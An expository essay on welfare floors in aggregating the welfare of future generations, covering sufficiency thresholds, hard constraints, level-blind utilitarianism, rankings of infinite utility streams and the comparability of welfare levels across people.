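# Absolute welfare floors in aggregating the welfare of future generations

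## Welfare across generations and what a floor is

Many public decisions, such as burning cheap coal, emptying a fishery or borrowing heavily, make some generations better off and others worse off. To judge such a decision as a whole, we have to combine those effects into one verdict. Economists and philosophers study methods for doing this in a field called social choice theory. Some methods count only how much each generation gains or loses. Others also consider how well off each generation is in absolute terms, and a few of these include a welfare floor, which is a rule that gives special importance to keeping people or generations at or above a set level. Theorists disagree about whether a good method needs a floor.

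Welfare in this literature usually means how good a whole life is for the person living it, and utility is the number that measures it. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) count enjoyment, health, length of life, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships as parts of welfare.

### Adding up a stream

A utility stream is a list giving the welfare of each generation in order, possibly without end. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, lets each entry stand for the average welfare of one generation, keeps the size of the population constant, and ignores how welfare varies within a generation. (That last simplification matters for floors. An average of 30 can hide a good many people at 4.) The same assumptions hold for this example, in which two policies affect three generations:

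- Policy A gives (30, 30, 30).
- Policy B gives (60, 40, 4).

On this scale, 0 is a neutral life, one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences, and 10 is a life in which a person has enough. Under B, people in the third generation have lives worth living but are 6 points short of having enough, while the two generations before them live very well.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare. Policy A adds up to 90 and policy B to 104, so B is better by 14 on this view. A floor at 10 favours A, which keeps every generation above 10, while B leaves the third generation below it. The sum is level-blind, meaning that adding the same amounts to both policies, person by person, never changes its ranking. For example, if the third generation gets 20 more under each policy, B still leads by 14, although nobody is now below 10.

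Most theorists accept two weaker principles, at least for a finite number of generations. Under Strong Pareto, an outcome is better if at least one generation gains and none loses, so (30, 30, 31) beats (30, 30, 30). Under Anonymity, the order of the generations is irrelevant, so (60, 40, 4) is exactly as good as (4, 40, 60). Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that utilitarianism satisfies both principles, as do some rules that put the worst off first. Even together, the two principles don't rank A against B, because however B is reordered, some generation does better than under A and another does worse.

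Economists rarely use the plain sum for long-term policy. According to *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025), the most common rule is discounted utilitarianism, which multiplies each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate. At 1 percent per period, welfare 100 periods ahead counts for about 37 percent of its actual value. If a generation lasts thirty years and the rate is 1 percent a year, the second generation gets a weight of about 0.74 and the third about 0.55. The totals become 69 for A and 92 for B, and B's lead grows from 14 to 23. If B's order is reversed to (4, 40, 60), its discounted total drops to 66 and it ranks below A. Discounting therefore violates anonymity, giving some protection against a bad start and very little against a bad end. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called the practice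 "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

Ramsey nevertheless used a discount rate in some of his own work, because the plain sum cannot rank some infinite streams. A constant stream at 30 and a constant stream at 31, for example, both add up to infinity. Lauwers and William Zame later found that nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of infinite streams that satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity. Neither problem arises with only three generations.

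If a usable rule requires discounting, the choice of rate matters, but even a low rate can favour a plan that leaves later generations with nothing. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested for the benefit of people 200 years from now must return about $16 to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4 percent, and about $206 at 2.7 percent. Lauwers also describes a society that lives off a forest. Every generation can take only what regrows, for a welfare of 0.25 each, for ever. Or some number of generations can hold back at 0.1 while the forest expands, after which an equal number fell it and enjoy 1 each, and everyone later gets 0. On a discounted scale where the steady plan scores 0.25, the felling plan can score 0.3025 if the felling begins when the discount weight has shrunk to about 0.45. A lower rate only moves that point further into the future.

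John Ferejohn and Talbot Page concluded in 1978 that the search for a fair rate of discount was "a vain one". They suggested looking for principles of equity that could serve as side conditions on discounting. A condition that no generation's welfare may fall below 0.1 would save the forest.

### Five things called a floor

People use "floor" for a side condition of that sort and for at least four other ideas, which serve different purposes.

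A life below the neutral level is not worth living for the person who has it. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, follow the usual convention and set this level at zero. By itself, the neutral level is only a reference point for interpreting welfare numbers. A floor could be set there, but it would give no reason to object to B, because everyone is above zero in both A and B.

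A critical level is the lifetime welfare at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism sets it at zero, and some theorists set it higher. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the critical level from the welfare of each life before summing. With a critical level of 10, and each generation treated as a single person, A comes to 60 and B to 74. The gap is still 14, because both policies contain the same number of lives. Adding a fourth generation at 4 to policy A raises the plain sum from 90 to 94 but lowers the critical-level total from 60 to 54. So a critical level of 10 makes it bad to create an extra generation at 4, but it has no effect on a choice that pushes a generation down to 4 when that generation will exist either way. People who want a floor for the sake of future generations are often worried about the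 second kind of choice.

A sufficiency threshold, usually written θ, is the level at which a person has enough. It can be combined with absolute priority, the rule that any improvement below the threshold outweighs every improvement above it. A then ranks above B, and would even if B gave the first generation 6,000 instead of 60.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, points out that a threshold view also has to say how to allocate benefits above and below the line. Timmer gives an example with a threshold of 10 and two possible distributions among four people, (9, 9, 50, 500) and (1, 10, 15, 15). People who accept this threshold can still disagree about which distribution is better. Someone who wants as few people as possible below the line prefers the second, where only one person has less than 10. Someone who wants to minimise the total shortfall prefers the first, where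 the shortfall is 2 rather than 9.

A hard constraint forbids every policy that leaves a generation below the line. Some other method, perhaps the discounted sum, then picks the best of the remaining policies. With the line at 10, B is forbidden, which leaves only A. A hard constraint differs from a sufficiency threshold when no policy meets the line. Suppose the only policies available are B and one that gives (20, 20, 9). A constraint forbids both and provides no way to choose between them, whereas a rule that minimises shortfalls below a threshold picks (20, 20, 9), because missing by 1 is better than missing by 6. Anyone who proposes a hard constraint for an uncertain future therefore needs to explain what to do when every option violates it.

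Finally, some people use "floor" for the lowest level that anyone actually reaches, which is 30 under A and 4 under B. The maximin rule ranks outcomes by that level alone, with no fixed threshold, so it ranks A above B. If the third generation under B had 20 instead, B would be (60, 40, 20), with a total of 120. Everyone would then have enough, a constraint at 10 would permit both policies, and B would have the larger total. Maximin would still rank A higher, because 30 is more than 20.

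| Called a floor | What it does | When it applies | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral level (0) | Marks where a life is worth living for the person who has it | Whenever we read a welfare number | No verdict of its own; the sum still gives B |
| Critical level | Sets the welfare an added life must exceed to improve the outcome | When policies differ in how many people exist | No effect; the sum still gives B |
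| Sufficiency threshold (10), with absolute priority | Puts gains below the line ahead of all gains above it | When someone might have less than enough | A |
| Hard constraint (10) | Forbids policies that leave a generation below the line | Before ranking, provided some policy passes | A, because B is forbidden |
| Lowest level reached | Ranks outcomes by their worst-off generation | In every comparison, however well off everyone is | A |

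Only the sufficiency threshold and the hard constraint are welfare floors in the strict sense, because only they protect a fixed absolute level of welfare. Maximin also ranks A above B, but it gives no reason to treat 10 as a threshold.

### Reservation levels

The number at which a floor is set is sometimes called the reservation level. Labour economics has a similar term, the reservation wage, which *Reservation Wages Revisited* (Davis and Krolikowski, 2024) defines as the lowest wage offer an unemployed worker would accept. Decision analysts use the exact phrase "reservation level" for choices with several objectives. In *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, Wierzbicki (1998) asks the user for two numbers per objective, an aspiration level that would be good to achieve and a reservation level that the outcome should achieve if at all possible. The textbook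 *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the reservation level as the minimum acceptable performance.

Wierzbicki's method can be applied to generations fairly easily by treating each generation's welfare as an objective. Each objective scores 0 at its reservation level and 1 at its aspiration level, and the overall score depends almost entirely on the lowest of these scores. Suppose each generation has a reservation level of 10 and an aspiration level of 30. Under A, all three generations score 1. Under B, the third generation's score is negative, and no surplus for the other two can offset that, so the method ranks A higher. If even the best available option has a negative overall score, no policy can meet all the reservation levels together. The method still returns the option that comes closest, whereas a hard constraint would return none.

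Applied to future welfare, the term still implies that gains elsewhere do not fully compensate for falling below a certain level. But future generations cannot turn down the world they inherit, whereas a worker can turn down an offer and keep searching, and the reservation wage depends on what that search is likely to bring. Reservation wages can also fall over time, as they did by about 0.3 percent for each week out of work in Davis and Krolikowski's survey of people receiving unemployment benefits in Illinois. An absolute welfare floor cannot fall just because the options have become worse. It has to come from a judgement about how good a life is, which is much harder to obtain than a survey answer about pay.

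### Two questions

People who prefer A to B often endorse a floor without first answering two separate questions. The first is whether a method for combining the welfare of generations should respond to absolute levels at all. The second is whether, if it should, it needs a fixed cut-off to do so.

A view can take welfare levels into account without using a cut-off. One way is to add the square roots of each generation's welfare, so that a given gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. A then scores about 16.4 and B about 16.1, so A ranks higher without any reference to the number 10. A cut-off makes a difference only when more welfare above it is at stake. If the first generation's welfare under B rises from 60 to 70, B's square-root total rises to about 16.7 and B ranks higher. A floor at 10 with absolute priority still favours A, however high that generation's welfare rises,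 and its defenders have to explain why a shortfall of 6 should outweigh a gain of any size to the first generation.

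## Aggregation that counts only gains and losses

Total utilitarianism puts B ahead of A by 14, and the gap stays at 14 whatever welfare the three generations have from other sources. Anyone who wants a method to respond to absolute levels has to object to that. A small amendment to the sum is not enough, because when the number of people is finite, the sum is the only method that has the property behind the constant gap and also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity.

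### What level-blindness requires

A method is level-blind if adding the same list w of amounts, one for each person, to two utility streams u and v for the same people never changes how it ranks them. The amounts can be positive or negative and can vary from person to person, but each person gets the same amount in both streams. If w = −v, the streams become u − v and a stream of zeros, and their ranking stays the same. A level-blind ranking of u and v therefore depends only on each person's gain or loss in going from v to u.

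Nakamura calls this property full additivity and treats it as a form of additive independence. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, call it Zero Independence. They explain that it is equivalent to what social choice theorists call translation scale invariance when both outcomes contain the same people.

Suppose the third generation will discover a medicine worth 20 to it, whichever policy the first generation adopts. Adding (0, 0, 20) to both policies turns A into (30, 30, 50) and B into (60, 40, 24). A total utilitarian still favours B by 14. A defender of a floor at 10, who favoured A before, now favours B too, because nobody falls below 10 under either policy and B has more welfare above the floor (assuming welfare there is simply added up).

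Bad luck that is the same under both policies doesn't change the difference between their sums either. If a disease lowers the third generation's welfare by 10 under both policies, A becomes (30, 30, 20) and B becomes (60, 40, −6). The third generation's lives are now not worth living under B, but B's sum is still 14 higher.

Nakamura describes two readings of this axiom, each of which gives a reason to accept it. On the more common one, the axiom expresses a limit on what we can compare. Each generation's welfare scale has its own zero point, and nobody knows how those zero points line up, so moving one of them shouldn't change a ranking. In an example from Lauwers and Vallentyne, someone with 10 in one outcome and 5 in another would have 7 and 2 on a scale whose zero is 3 units higher, but the difference is 5 on both scales.

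The other reading applies even if we can compare levels. If u is at least as good as v, and w is as good as itself, then u combined with w should be at least as good as v combined with w. This assumes that the value of w doesn't depend on what we add it to. The medicine takes the third generation from 30 to 50 under A and from 4 to 24 under B. People who believe in floors think the improvement under B is worth more, so they have no reason to accept the assumption.

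### Three axioms and one rule

For a fixed, finite number of people, any transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and level-blindness is total utilitarianism. Lauwers and Vallentyne note that Hervé Moulin used level-blindness to characterise finite utilitarianism this way in 1991. The proof is short, and a lemma of Nakamura's contains its main step.

Subtracting (1, 3) from both (1, 5) and (3, 3) leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These are the same two numbers in a different order, so by anonymity they are equally good. By level-blindness, adding (1, 3) back to both doesn't change how they compare. So (1, 5) and (3, 3) are equally good, even though only (3, 3) gives everyone the same welfare.

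The same move works for any transfer between two people, whatever the levels. It takes two transfers to rank A and B:

1. Start with B, which is (60, 40, 4), and move 30 from the first generation to the third to get (30, 40, 34). Subtracting (30, 40, 4) from both leaves (30, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 30), so the two are equally good.
2. Move 10 from the second generation to the third to get (30, 30, 44). Subtracting (30, 30, 34) leaves (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), so these are equally good too.
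3. Compare (30, 30, 44) with A, which is (30, 30, 30). By strong Pareto, the first is better.

So B is better than A, and the surplus of 14 in the last step is the difference between their sums. We can compare any other pair the same way, by shifting welfare until one outcome matches the other except for the surplus. We don't have to assume that the ranking is complete, because this procedure ranks every pair.

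A defender of floors who keeps strong Pareto and anonymity therefore has to reject level-blindness. In the first step, they can accept that (30, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 30) are equally good, but not that the two remain equally good after we add (30, 40, 4) to both. The third generation is then at 4 in one outcome and 34 in the other, and the floor is at 10. Giving up strong Pareto or anonymity instead wouldn't produce a floor. Discounted utilitarianism, for example, gives up anonymity and is as level-blind as the plain sum.

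The theorem supports utilitarianism less than the word "theorem" suggests. Nakamura points out that the proof uses anonymity and a weak form of level-blindness only through their joint consequence, which Blackorby and colleagues had called incremental equity. This is the principle that if we have an extra amount of welfare to give, it doesn't matter who gets it, which is already most of utilitarianism. Someone who thinks 6 extra units matter more to a generation at 4 than to a generation at 60 will reject incremental equity and learn nothing new from the proof. The theorem is more useful for showing that a method can't be level-blind and impartial, satisfy strong Pareto, and still give even slight weight to how welfare is distributed.

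### Separability asks for less

Level-blindness is easy to confuse with a weaker axiom called separability. Under separability, people who have the same welfare in both outcomes make no difference to the ranking. For instance, how well the Romans lived shouldn't affect our decisions about coal, since we can't change it.

Every level-blind method is separable, because changing the level of a person whom the choice doesn't affect is the same as adding the same amount to that person's welfare in both outcomes. But not every separable method is level-blind, because separability only lets us change the levels of unaffected people, while level-blindness also lets us change the levels of people whom the choice affects.

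Adding up the square roots of people's welfare is separable, because a person with the same welfare in both outcomes contributes the same square root to both totals. But it isn't level-blind, since A ranks higher without the medicine, and B ranks higher with it, by about 19.0 to 18.0. In *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, D'Aspremont (2007) studies the family of such rules, each of which applies some continuous, increasing transformation to everyone's welfare and then adds up the results.

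Many floor views are also separable. One such rule first minimises the total shortfall below 10 and then, if two outcomes tie on that, maximises the sum. An unaffected generation adds the same shortfall and the same welfare to both outcomes, so again it doesn't affect their ranking. Maximin is not separable. It treats (60, 40, 4) and (30, 30, 4) as equally good, because the lowest level in each is 4, but if the third generation has 50 in both, it ranks the first outcome higher, because the lowest levels are then 40 and 30. The argument about the Romans therefore counts against maximin but not against most floor views. Using it against floors would require a further argument that the levels of affected people are irrelevant too.

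### Futures without end

Even strong Pareto and anonymity can conflict when the series of generations is infinite. Suppose welfare alternates between 10 and 30, as in (10, 30, 10, 30, …), and we raise the first generation to 30. Strong Pareto ranks the new stream as better. But both streams contain infinitely many generations at 10 and infinitely many at 30, so one is a reordering of the other, and full anonymity ranks them as equally good. Economists usually respond by limiting anonymity to reorderings that move only finitely many generations.

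Limiting anonymity isn't enough to save ordinary welfare scores. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous, complete ranking of endless welfare streams satisfies both a standard Pareto principle and impartiality between any two generations. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in everyone's welfare can't suddenly reverse a verdict. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and asked only for a score, a real number for each stream that is higher for better streams. Their result, as Goodman and Lederman (2024) state it in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, is that no such score satisfies both strong Pareto and the limited form of anonymity, provided welfare can take enough different values. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings without a score do exist, but later results by Lauwers and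 Zame show that nobody can explicitly describe them.

None of these results depends on ignoring absolute welfare levels. They apply to a rule with a floor just as they do to the sum, so they give no reason to prefer either.

One solution is to accept a ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In 1965, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker both worked on criteria that compare running totals. Under the catching-up criterion, stream u is at least as good as stream v if, from some generation onwards, u's running total never falls below v's. Under the stricter overtaking criterion, u is better only if its running total is strictly ahead from some generation onwards, and the two streams tie only if their totals eventually stay equal. A constant 31 beats a constant 30 on both criteria, because its lead grows by 1 with each generation. If policies A and B both give every later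 generation 30, B is ahead by 14 from the third generation onwards, so it ranks higher. If the lead keeps switching sides, as in 1, −1, 1, −1, neither criterion ranks the streams.

Running totals can use transformed welfare instead of plain welfare. D'Aspremont shows that leximin (comparing the worst off first) and every rule in the transformed-sum family extend to endless streams in much the same way, so the utilitarian version has no special claim to the infinite case. They extend this way because anyone who adopts one of these rules for all choices affecting just two people must also use it for any larger finite group, much as two-person transfers were enough to rank A and B above. The present generation therefore can't consistently judge its own distribution by one of these rules and the distribution between generations by another. D'Aspremont notes that this could look like the first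 generation imposing its values on all the others or, more favourably, like consistency over time.

A more serious problem for overtaking is that its verdict can depend on the order in which we count. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010) gives an example, with the numbers here multiplied by 20. One stream is (30, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, …) and the other is (0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, …). The first stream's running total is always ahead, by 30 and 10 in turn. If we rearrange both streams in the same way, so that they begin (0, 0, 30, 0, 20, …) and (20, 20, 0, 20, 0, …), the second is always ahead. This may be tolerable when the entries stand for generations, which come in an order. It is harder to accept when they stand for individual people, since people within a generation have no natural order.

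### Lauwers and Vallentyne's argument

Lauwers and Vallentyne rely on level-blindness to compare endless outcomes without using any order. They were replying to Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero, who argued in 2000 that giving everyone more need not improve an infinite world. If one person is at each welfare level …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, then after everyone gains 1 there is still one person at each level, so the overall pattern hasn't changed.

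The reply begins with a world where everyone is at 0. If one person is raised to 1, the total goes from 0 to 1, so the new world is better. Raising everyone else to 1 surely doesn't make things worse, so a world of 1s is better than a world of 0s. A world of 2s and a world of 1s both have infinite totals, so the totals don't rank them. But level-blindness lets us subtract 1 from everyone in both worlds without changing the ranking. This reduces the comparison to 1s against 0s, so the world of 2s is better.

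The resulting rule adds up all the gains in moving from one outcome to the other and, separately, all the losses. If at least one of these totals is finite, the larger total determines which outcome ranks higher. If both are infinite, the outcomes are not ranked. So B followed by 30 for ever ranks above A followed by 30 for ever, because the gains total 40 and the losses 26. But if society repeats B's pattern for ever, as (60, 40, 4, 60, 40, 4, …), and the alternative is 30 for ever, both totals are infinite and there is no ranking.

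Lauwers and Vallentyne also wanted to show that such pairs really are incomparable. They used the principle that if U is better than V, U remains better after any number of transfers, even infinitely many, that move people closer to zero from either side without crossing it. Goodman and Lederman found a counterexample. An outcome where infinitely many people have 2 and infinitely many others have −2 is better than one where the first group has only 1 and the second is unchanged. Transfers can bring everyone in the better outcome to 0, so the principle implies that a world of 0s is also better than the other outcome. But the gains and losses between those two are both infinite, so the rule doesn't rank them. The proof does work if the principle covers only comparisons with a world of 0s.

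Goodman and Lederman have a different argument that some gaps are unavoidable. They require that a ranking stay the same when people are relabelled in the same way in both outcomes. Suppose one outcome gives good lives to one infinite group and the other gives them to a separate infinite group, with everyone else at 0. Swapping the groups turns each outcome into the other, so neither can be better. If they were equally good, taking the good life away from one person in the first outcome would make it worse than the second. But infinitely many people in the first outcome would still have good lives, so they could be swapped with the second group in the same way, and the first outcome can't be worse. The two outcomes therefore can't be ranked.

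They also prove that, when welfare takes only finitely many values in each outcome, no ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, this relabelling condition and an axiom about mixing outcomes while comparing more pairs than the gains-and-losses rule does. They acknowledge that the mixing axiom excludes some forms of egalitarianism. Lauwers and Vallentyne address their argument to people who already add up welfare in finite cases, and say it isn't meant to persuade egalitarians. These papers therefore show how a utilitarian can extend the sum to infinite cases, but they don't give a defender of floors a reason to become a utilitarian.

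### The long-run average

Nakamura takes the opposite approach, keeping completeness and continuity and weakening Pareto instead. In the September 2026 revision of the paper, a stream only has to count as better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. Among bounded streams whose long-run average exists, exactly one complete ranking then satisfies that weak Pareto principle, limited anonymity, continuity and two further axioms. It ranks streams by the long-run average, which is the limit of the average welfare of the first T generations as T grows. (Discounted utilitarianism approaches the same ranking as the discount rate falls towards zero, if we scale the weights to add up to 1.)

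One-generation additivity is level-blindness for changes to a single generation. With finitely many generations, applying it repeatedly gives full level-blindness, but with infinitely many it is weaker. Mean consistency connects finite comparisons to infinite ones. For any T, each stream can be modified by giving every generation after the first T the average welfare of those T generations. If the modified u is at least as good as the modified v for every large enough T, then u is at least as good as v.

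Two rules that respond to levels show what each axiom contributes. Ranking streams by the lowest level that anyone reaches satisfies all the axioms except one-generation additivity. Ranking them by the lowest level that generations keep returning to, however far ahead we look, satisfies all of them except mean consistency. This second rule satisfies one-generation additivity trivially, because no single generation ever affects the ranking. So in the infinite case, the weak form of level-blindness excludes concern for the worst off only when combined with mean consistency.

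Suppose 1,000 generations live at −100, far below the point where life is worth living, and everyone after them lives at 50. The average over the first T generations (once T is past 1,000) is 50 − 150,000/T. After a million generations it is 49.85, and in the limit it is 50. Ranked by long-run average, this stream therefore ties with one in which everybody has 50 from the start. It also ties with a stream that alternates endlessly between 0 and 100.

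The two ties have different causes. The first comes from the weakened Pareto principle and the exclusive attention to the long run, which together keep the 1,000 miserable generations from affecting the ranking. The catching-up criterion is also level-blind, yet it puts the steady 50 ahead of the first stream by 150,000. Ranking by the lowest recurring level, which is far from utilitarian, also ties those two streams. The alternation is a better test of level-blindness, because half of all generations have neutral lives for ever and the average treats this as fully made up for by the other half.

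Some streams have no long-run average. If 1 generation has 0, the next 2 have 100, the next 4 have 0, the next 8 have 100 and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about 33 and 67 forever. With full level-blindness, Nakamura's axioms imply only that the stream's value lies in that range. The proof that a suitable ranking of all bounded streams exists doesn't give a way to construct one.

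A finer measure would at least register the 1,000 generations. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, assigns endless sums values from the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 50 for ever is worth 50ω, and the stream with 1,000 generations at −100 is worth 50ω − 150,000. Changing one term changes the total by exactly that amount. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't exclude this, because the scores aren't real numbers. However, some totals are indeterminate. The running totals of (0, 100, 0, 100, …) equal those of a steady 50 after every even generation and are 50 behind after every odd one. The definition of the hyperreals requires a choice about which sets of positions count, and nobody can fully specify that choice. The alternating stream is worth either 50ω or 50ω − 50, depending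 on the choice. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if it holds on every choice, so the settled result here is that the steady stream is at least as good.

Even this refined sum ignores absolute levels of welfare. When infinitely many generations have welfare 0 instead of a steady 50, it counts the loss as at most 50. The table compares the methods on four pairs of streams, each with one constant stream and one that varies.

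| Varying stream, against constant stream | Catching-up | Gains against losses | Long-run average | Hyperreal sum | Hard constraint at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 4, then 30 for ever, against 30 for ever | Varying | Varying | Tie | Varying | Constant |
| 60, 40, 4 repeated for ever, against 30 for ever | Varying | No ranking | Varying | Varying | Constant |
| −100 for 1,000 generations, then 50 for ever, against 50 for ever | Constant | Constant | Tie | Constant | Constant |
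| 0 and 100 alternating for ever, against 50 for ever | Constant, but only because the alternation starts at 0 | No ranking | Tie | Constant or a tie | Constant |

### For and against level-blindness

The moral argument for level-blindness is that equal gains deserve equal weight. If a unit of welfare is equally good wherever it occurs, weighting it by the recipient's welfare level looks like favouritism. Defenders of floors can answer that anonymity already rules out favouritism, because a floor gives the same protection to any generation that falls to 4. Treating people equally requires treating their gains equally only if one already assumes level-blindness.

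Utilitarians can also say that the sum already favours the badly off in practice, because a thousand dollars usually adds more welfare to a poor life than to a rich one. Giving low welfare levels extra weight would then count poverty twice. This is a good reply to people who support floors because they are thinking about money. It doesn't help with B, where the third generation's welfare is 4 after all such effects are counted. The dispute is about whether low welfare itself deserves extra weight, and on that question the axiom restates the utilitarian position more than it supports it.

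The stronger argument is that counting only gains and losses doesn't require knowing each generation's level of welfare. Suppose analysts underestimate the third generation's welfare by the same amount in every forecast, perhaps because they are too pessimistic about economic growth. As with the medicine, the error appears on both sides and cancels, so the sum still ranks A and B correctly. The same error can change the result when a floor applies. If the third generation's true level under B is 10 rather than 4, nobody falls below the floor, so it gives no reason to prefer A.

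Level-blind methods still need comparable units. If each recorded unit for the first generation is worth half as much as a unit for the others, the first generation's gain under B is 15 instead of 30. The total change from A to B is then 15 + 10 − 26 = −1, so A has the higher total.

The information argument also depends on our not knowing how well off future people will be. A floor is useless, however attractive in principle, if nobody can tell whether people three centuries from now will have a welfare level of 4 or 24. But if we can tell, being able to calculate the sum of gains and losses without that information is no reason to ignore it.

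## Comparing absolute welfare levels between generations

A floor at 10 favours A over B only if the third generation's welfare level of 4 is measured on the same scale as the 10 at which people have enough. Ranking the two policies by total welfare requires only that units of welfare be comparable between generations. Applying a floor also requires comparable levels, and whether we can have these depends on which comparisons between people make sense. Economists usually approach that question through a classification that Amartya Sen introduced in 1970.

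### What each kind of comparison allows

Welfare numbers are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, so a person's three possible lives could score 1, 2 and 3 or, equally well, 1, 50 and 1,000. They are cardinal if the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too, as on a temperature scale. Neither property lets us compare one person's welfare with another's. Sen's approach handles such comparisons by listing the changes we could make to everyone's numbers without losing real information. An aggregation rule must give the same ranking before and after any such change. Economists call this requirement information invariance.

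The table uses results that Blackorby and Bossert set out, along with others from Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Every rule in the table counts an outcome as better if everyone gains.

| What we can compare | Changes that lose no information | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people (ordinal or cardinal) | Rescale each person's numbers separately | One person's welfare decides everything |
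| Levels only | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers | Maximin, leximin and other rules based on rank |
| Units only | Add a different constant for each person, and multiply all numbers by one positive factor | The sum, with or without fixed weights |
| Levels and units (full comparability) | Add one constant for everyone, and multiply all numbers by one positive factor | The sum, maximin, leximin and sums weighted by rank |
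| Levels and units, with a meaningful zero | Multiply all numbers by one positive factor | Also rules that give welfare below zero extra weight |
| Every number | None | Any rule, including a floor at 10 |

In the top row, cardinal numbers are no more useful than ordinal ones. The first generation gains 30 and the third loses 26 when we move from A to B, but if nothing connects their scales, we could equally write the gain as 1 and the loss as 1,000.

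Under unit comparability, each generation's scale can have its own zero point, so there is no fact about which generations are below 10. Suppose we lower the second generation's numbers by 35 and raise the third's by 6, under both policies. A becomes (30, −5, 36) and B becomes (60, 5, 10). These numbers describe the same lives, and B's sum is still 14 higher. But the total shortfall below 10, which was 0 under A and 6 under B, is now 15 under A and 5 under B. A rule that minimises the total shortfall therefore picks A with the original numbers and B with the new ones.

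The sum also has an information problem, though a smaller one. If one generation gains more than either of two others loses, we still don't know whether its gain exceeds their combined losses. Roberts proves that if we may only rank the gains and losses between the two outcomes by size, and no one person may decide everything, the only remaining rules count two people equally and ignore everyone else. Comparing the same people's gains across further possible outcomes can show how large the gains and losses are.

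Full comparability is not enough for a floor. Adding 6 to everyone's welfare under both policies gives (36, 36, 36) and (66, 46, 10). This preserves all comparisons of levels and gains between people, but nobody is below 10 any more. As Roberts points out, such comparisons cannot distinguish a society in "abject poverty" from one with "unlimited riches".

Full comparability also prevents a rule from becoming stricter as people approach destitution. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Doubling every number and subtracting 10 turns this pair into (10, 10) and (6, 18), which full comparability requires the rule to treat as equally good too. Someone who wants a floor at 7 would accept the first equivalence but reject the second, because 6 is below the floor.

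The restriction is even tighter for separable rules, which ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers considered separable rules for at least three people that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and a very mild equity condition. They proved that if such a rule uses no more information than full comparability provides, it either is leximin or ranks outcomes by total welfare whenever the totals differ. A rule that minimises the total shortfall below 10 and then maximises total welfare meets the other conditions but fits neither description, so it must use more information.

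### Fixing the scale

Roberts calls the missing element an independent norm, a level of welfare that we can identify without reference to how anyone else is doing. The level of a neutral life is one candidate. If we agree on which lives are neutral and set their welfare at 0, the only choice left is the size of the unit.

One norm is enough for a floor at the neutral level. In the earlier example, the disease turned A into (30, 30, 20) and B into (60, 40, −6). If negative welfare counts five times, A scores 80 and B scores 70. Doubling every number changes the scores to 160 and 140, so A still ranks higher. A floor at 10 needs a second norm, such as a description of a life with enough. Together, the two norms determine every number, as the freezing and boiling points of water determine the Celsius scale.

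Some floors require less information about welfare than others. For a hard constraint, it is enough to know whether each generation's lives are better or worse than the benchmark life. A rule that minimises total shortfalls also requires comparing the sizes of different people's shortfalls.

Standard information invariance can make a welfare floor look incoherent even when people agree on the benchmark. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) traces this to an ambiguity that Sen noticed in 1977. If everyone's welfare numbers double, either their lives have become better or we have halved the unit. The paper gives the example of a rule with a minimally acceptable level of 25, which compares two outcomes by total welfare if everyone reaches that level in both, and by maximin otherwise.

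1. Outcome x gives two people (40, 70) and outcome y gives them (50, 50). Everyone is above 25, so x wins by 110 to 100.
2. Everyone's welfare then really falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). One person is below 25 in x, so y wins.
3. Now someone halves the unit. The reduced lives score (40, 70) and (50, 50) again, and the minimally acceptable level becomes 50.

No one's welfare changes between the second step and the third, so y should still rank above x. But the numbers are the same as in the first step, where x ranked above y. The usual framework ranks using only the numbers, so it rules out the floor. Morreau and Weymark solve the problem by recording the scale along with the numbers, so that a floor of 25 converts to 50 just as 25 years converts to 50 half-years.

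Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, uses money to show why comparing levels requires a common unit. Incomes of 100 and 500 yen look better than 1 and 5 dollars if we leave out the currency, but they are identical at 100 yen to the dollar. Once we fix the unit and reference point, a rule can respond to absolute poverty as well as to inequality.

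So scale invariance is a weak objection to floors. It would be odd to reject a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because the number is different in miles. These repairs let us write a threshold down consistently, but we can't learn from them which lives are at 25.

### When the number of people changes

Utilitarians also need a norm when policies differ in how many people will live. Suppose policy A gives three generations a welfare of 30 each and policy C gives four generations 25 each, again treating each generation as one person. C has the higher total, 100 against 90. But if we subtract 15 from everyone's welfare, A has the higher total, 45 against 40.

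If one outcome contains n people and another contains m, adding k to everyone's welfare adds nk to the first total and mk to the second, so the difference between the totals changes by (n − m)k. This change is zero when n = m, which is why the choice of zero point didn't affect the comparison of A and B. When n and m differ, a large enough k of the right sign reverses the ranking. The fourth generation exists under C but not under A, so its contribution to the total depends entirely on how far above zero we place its welfare.

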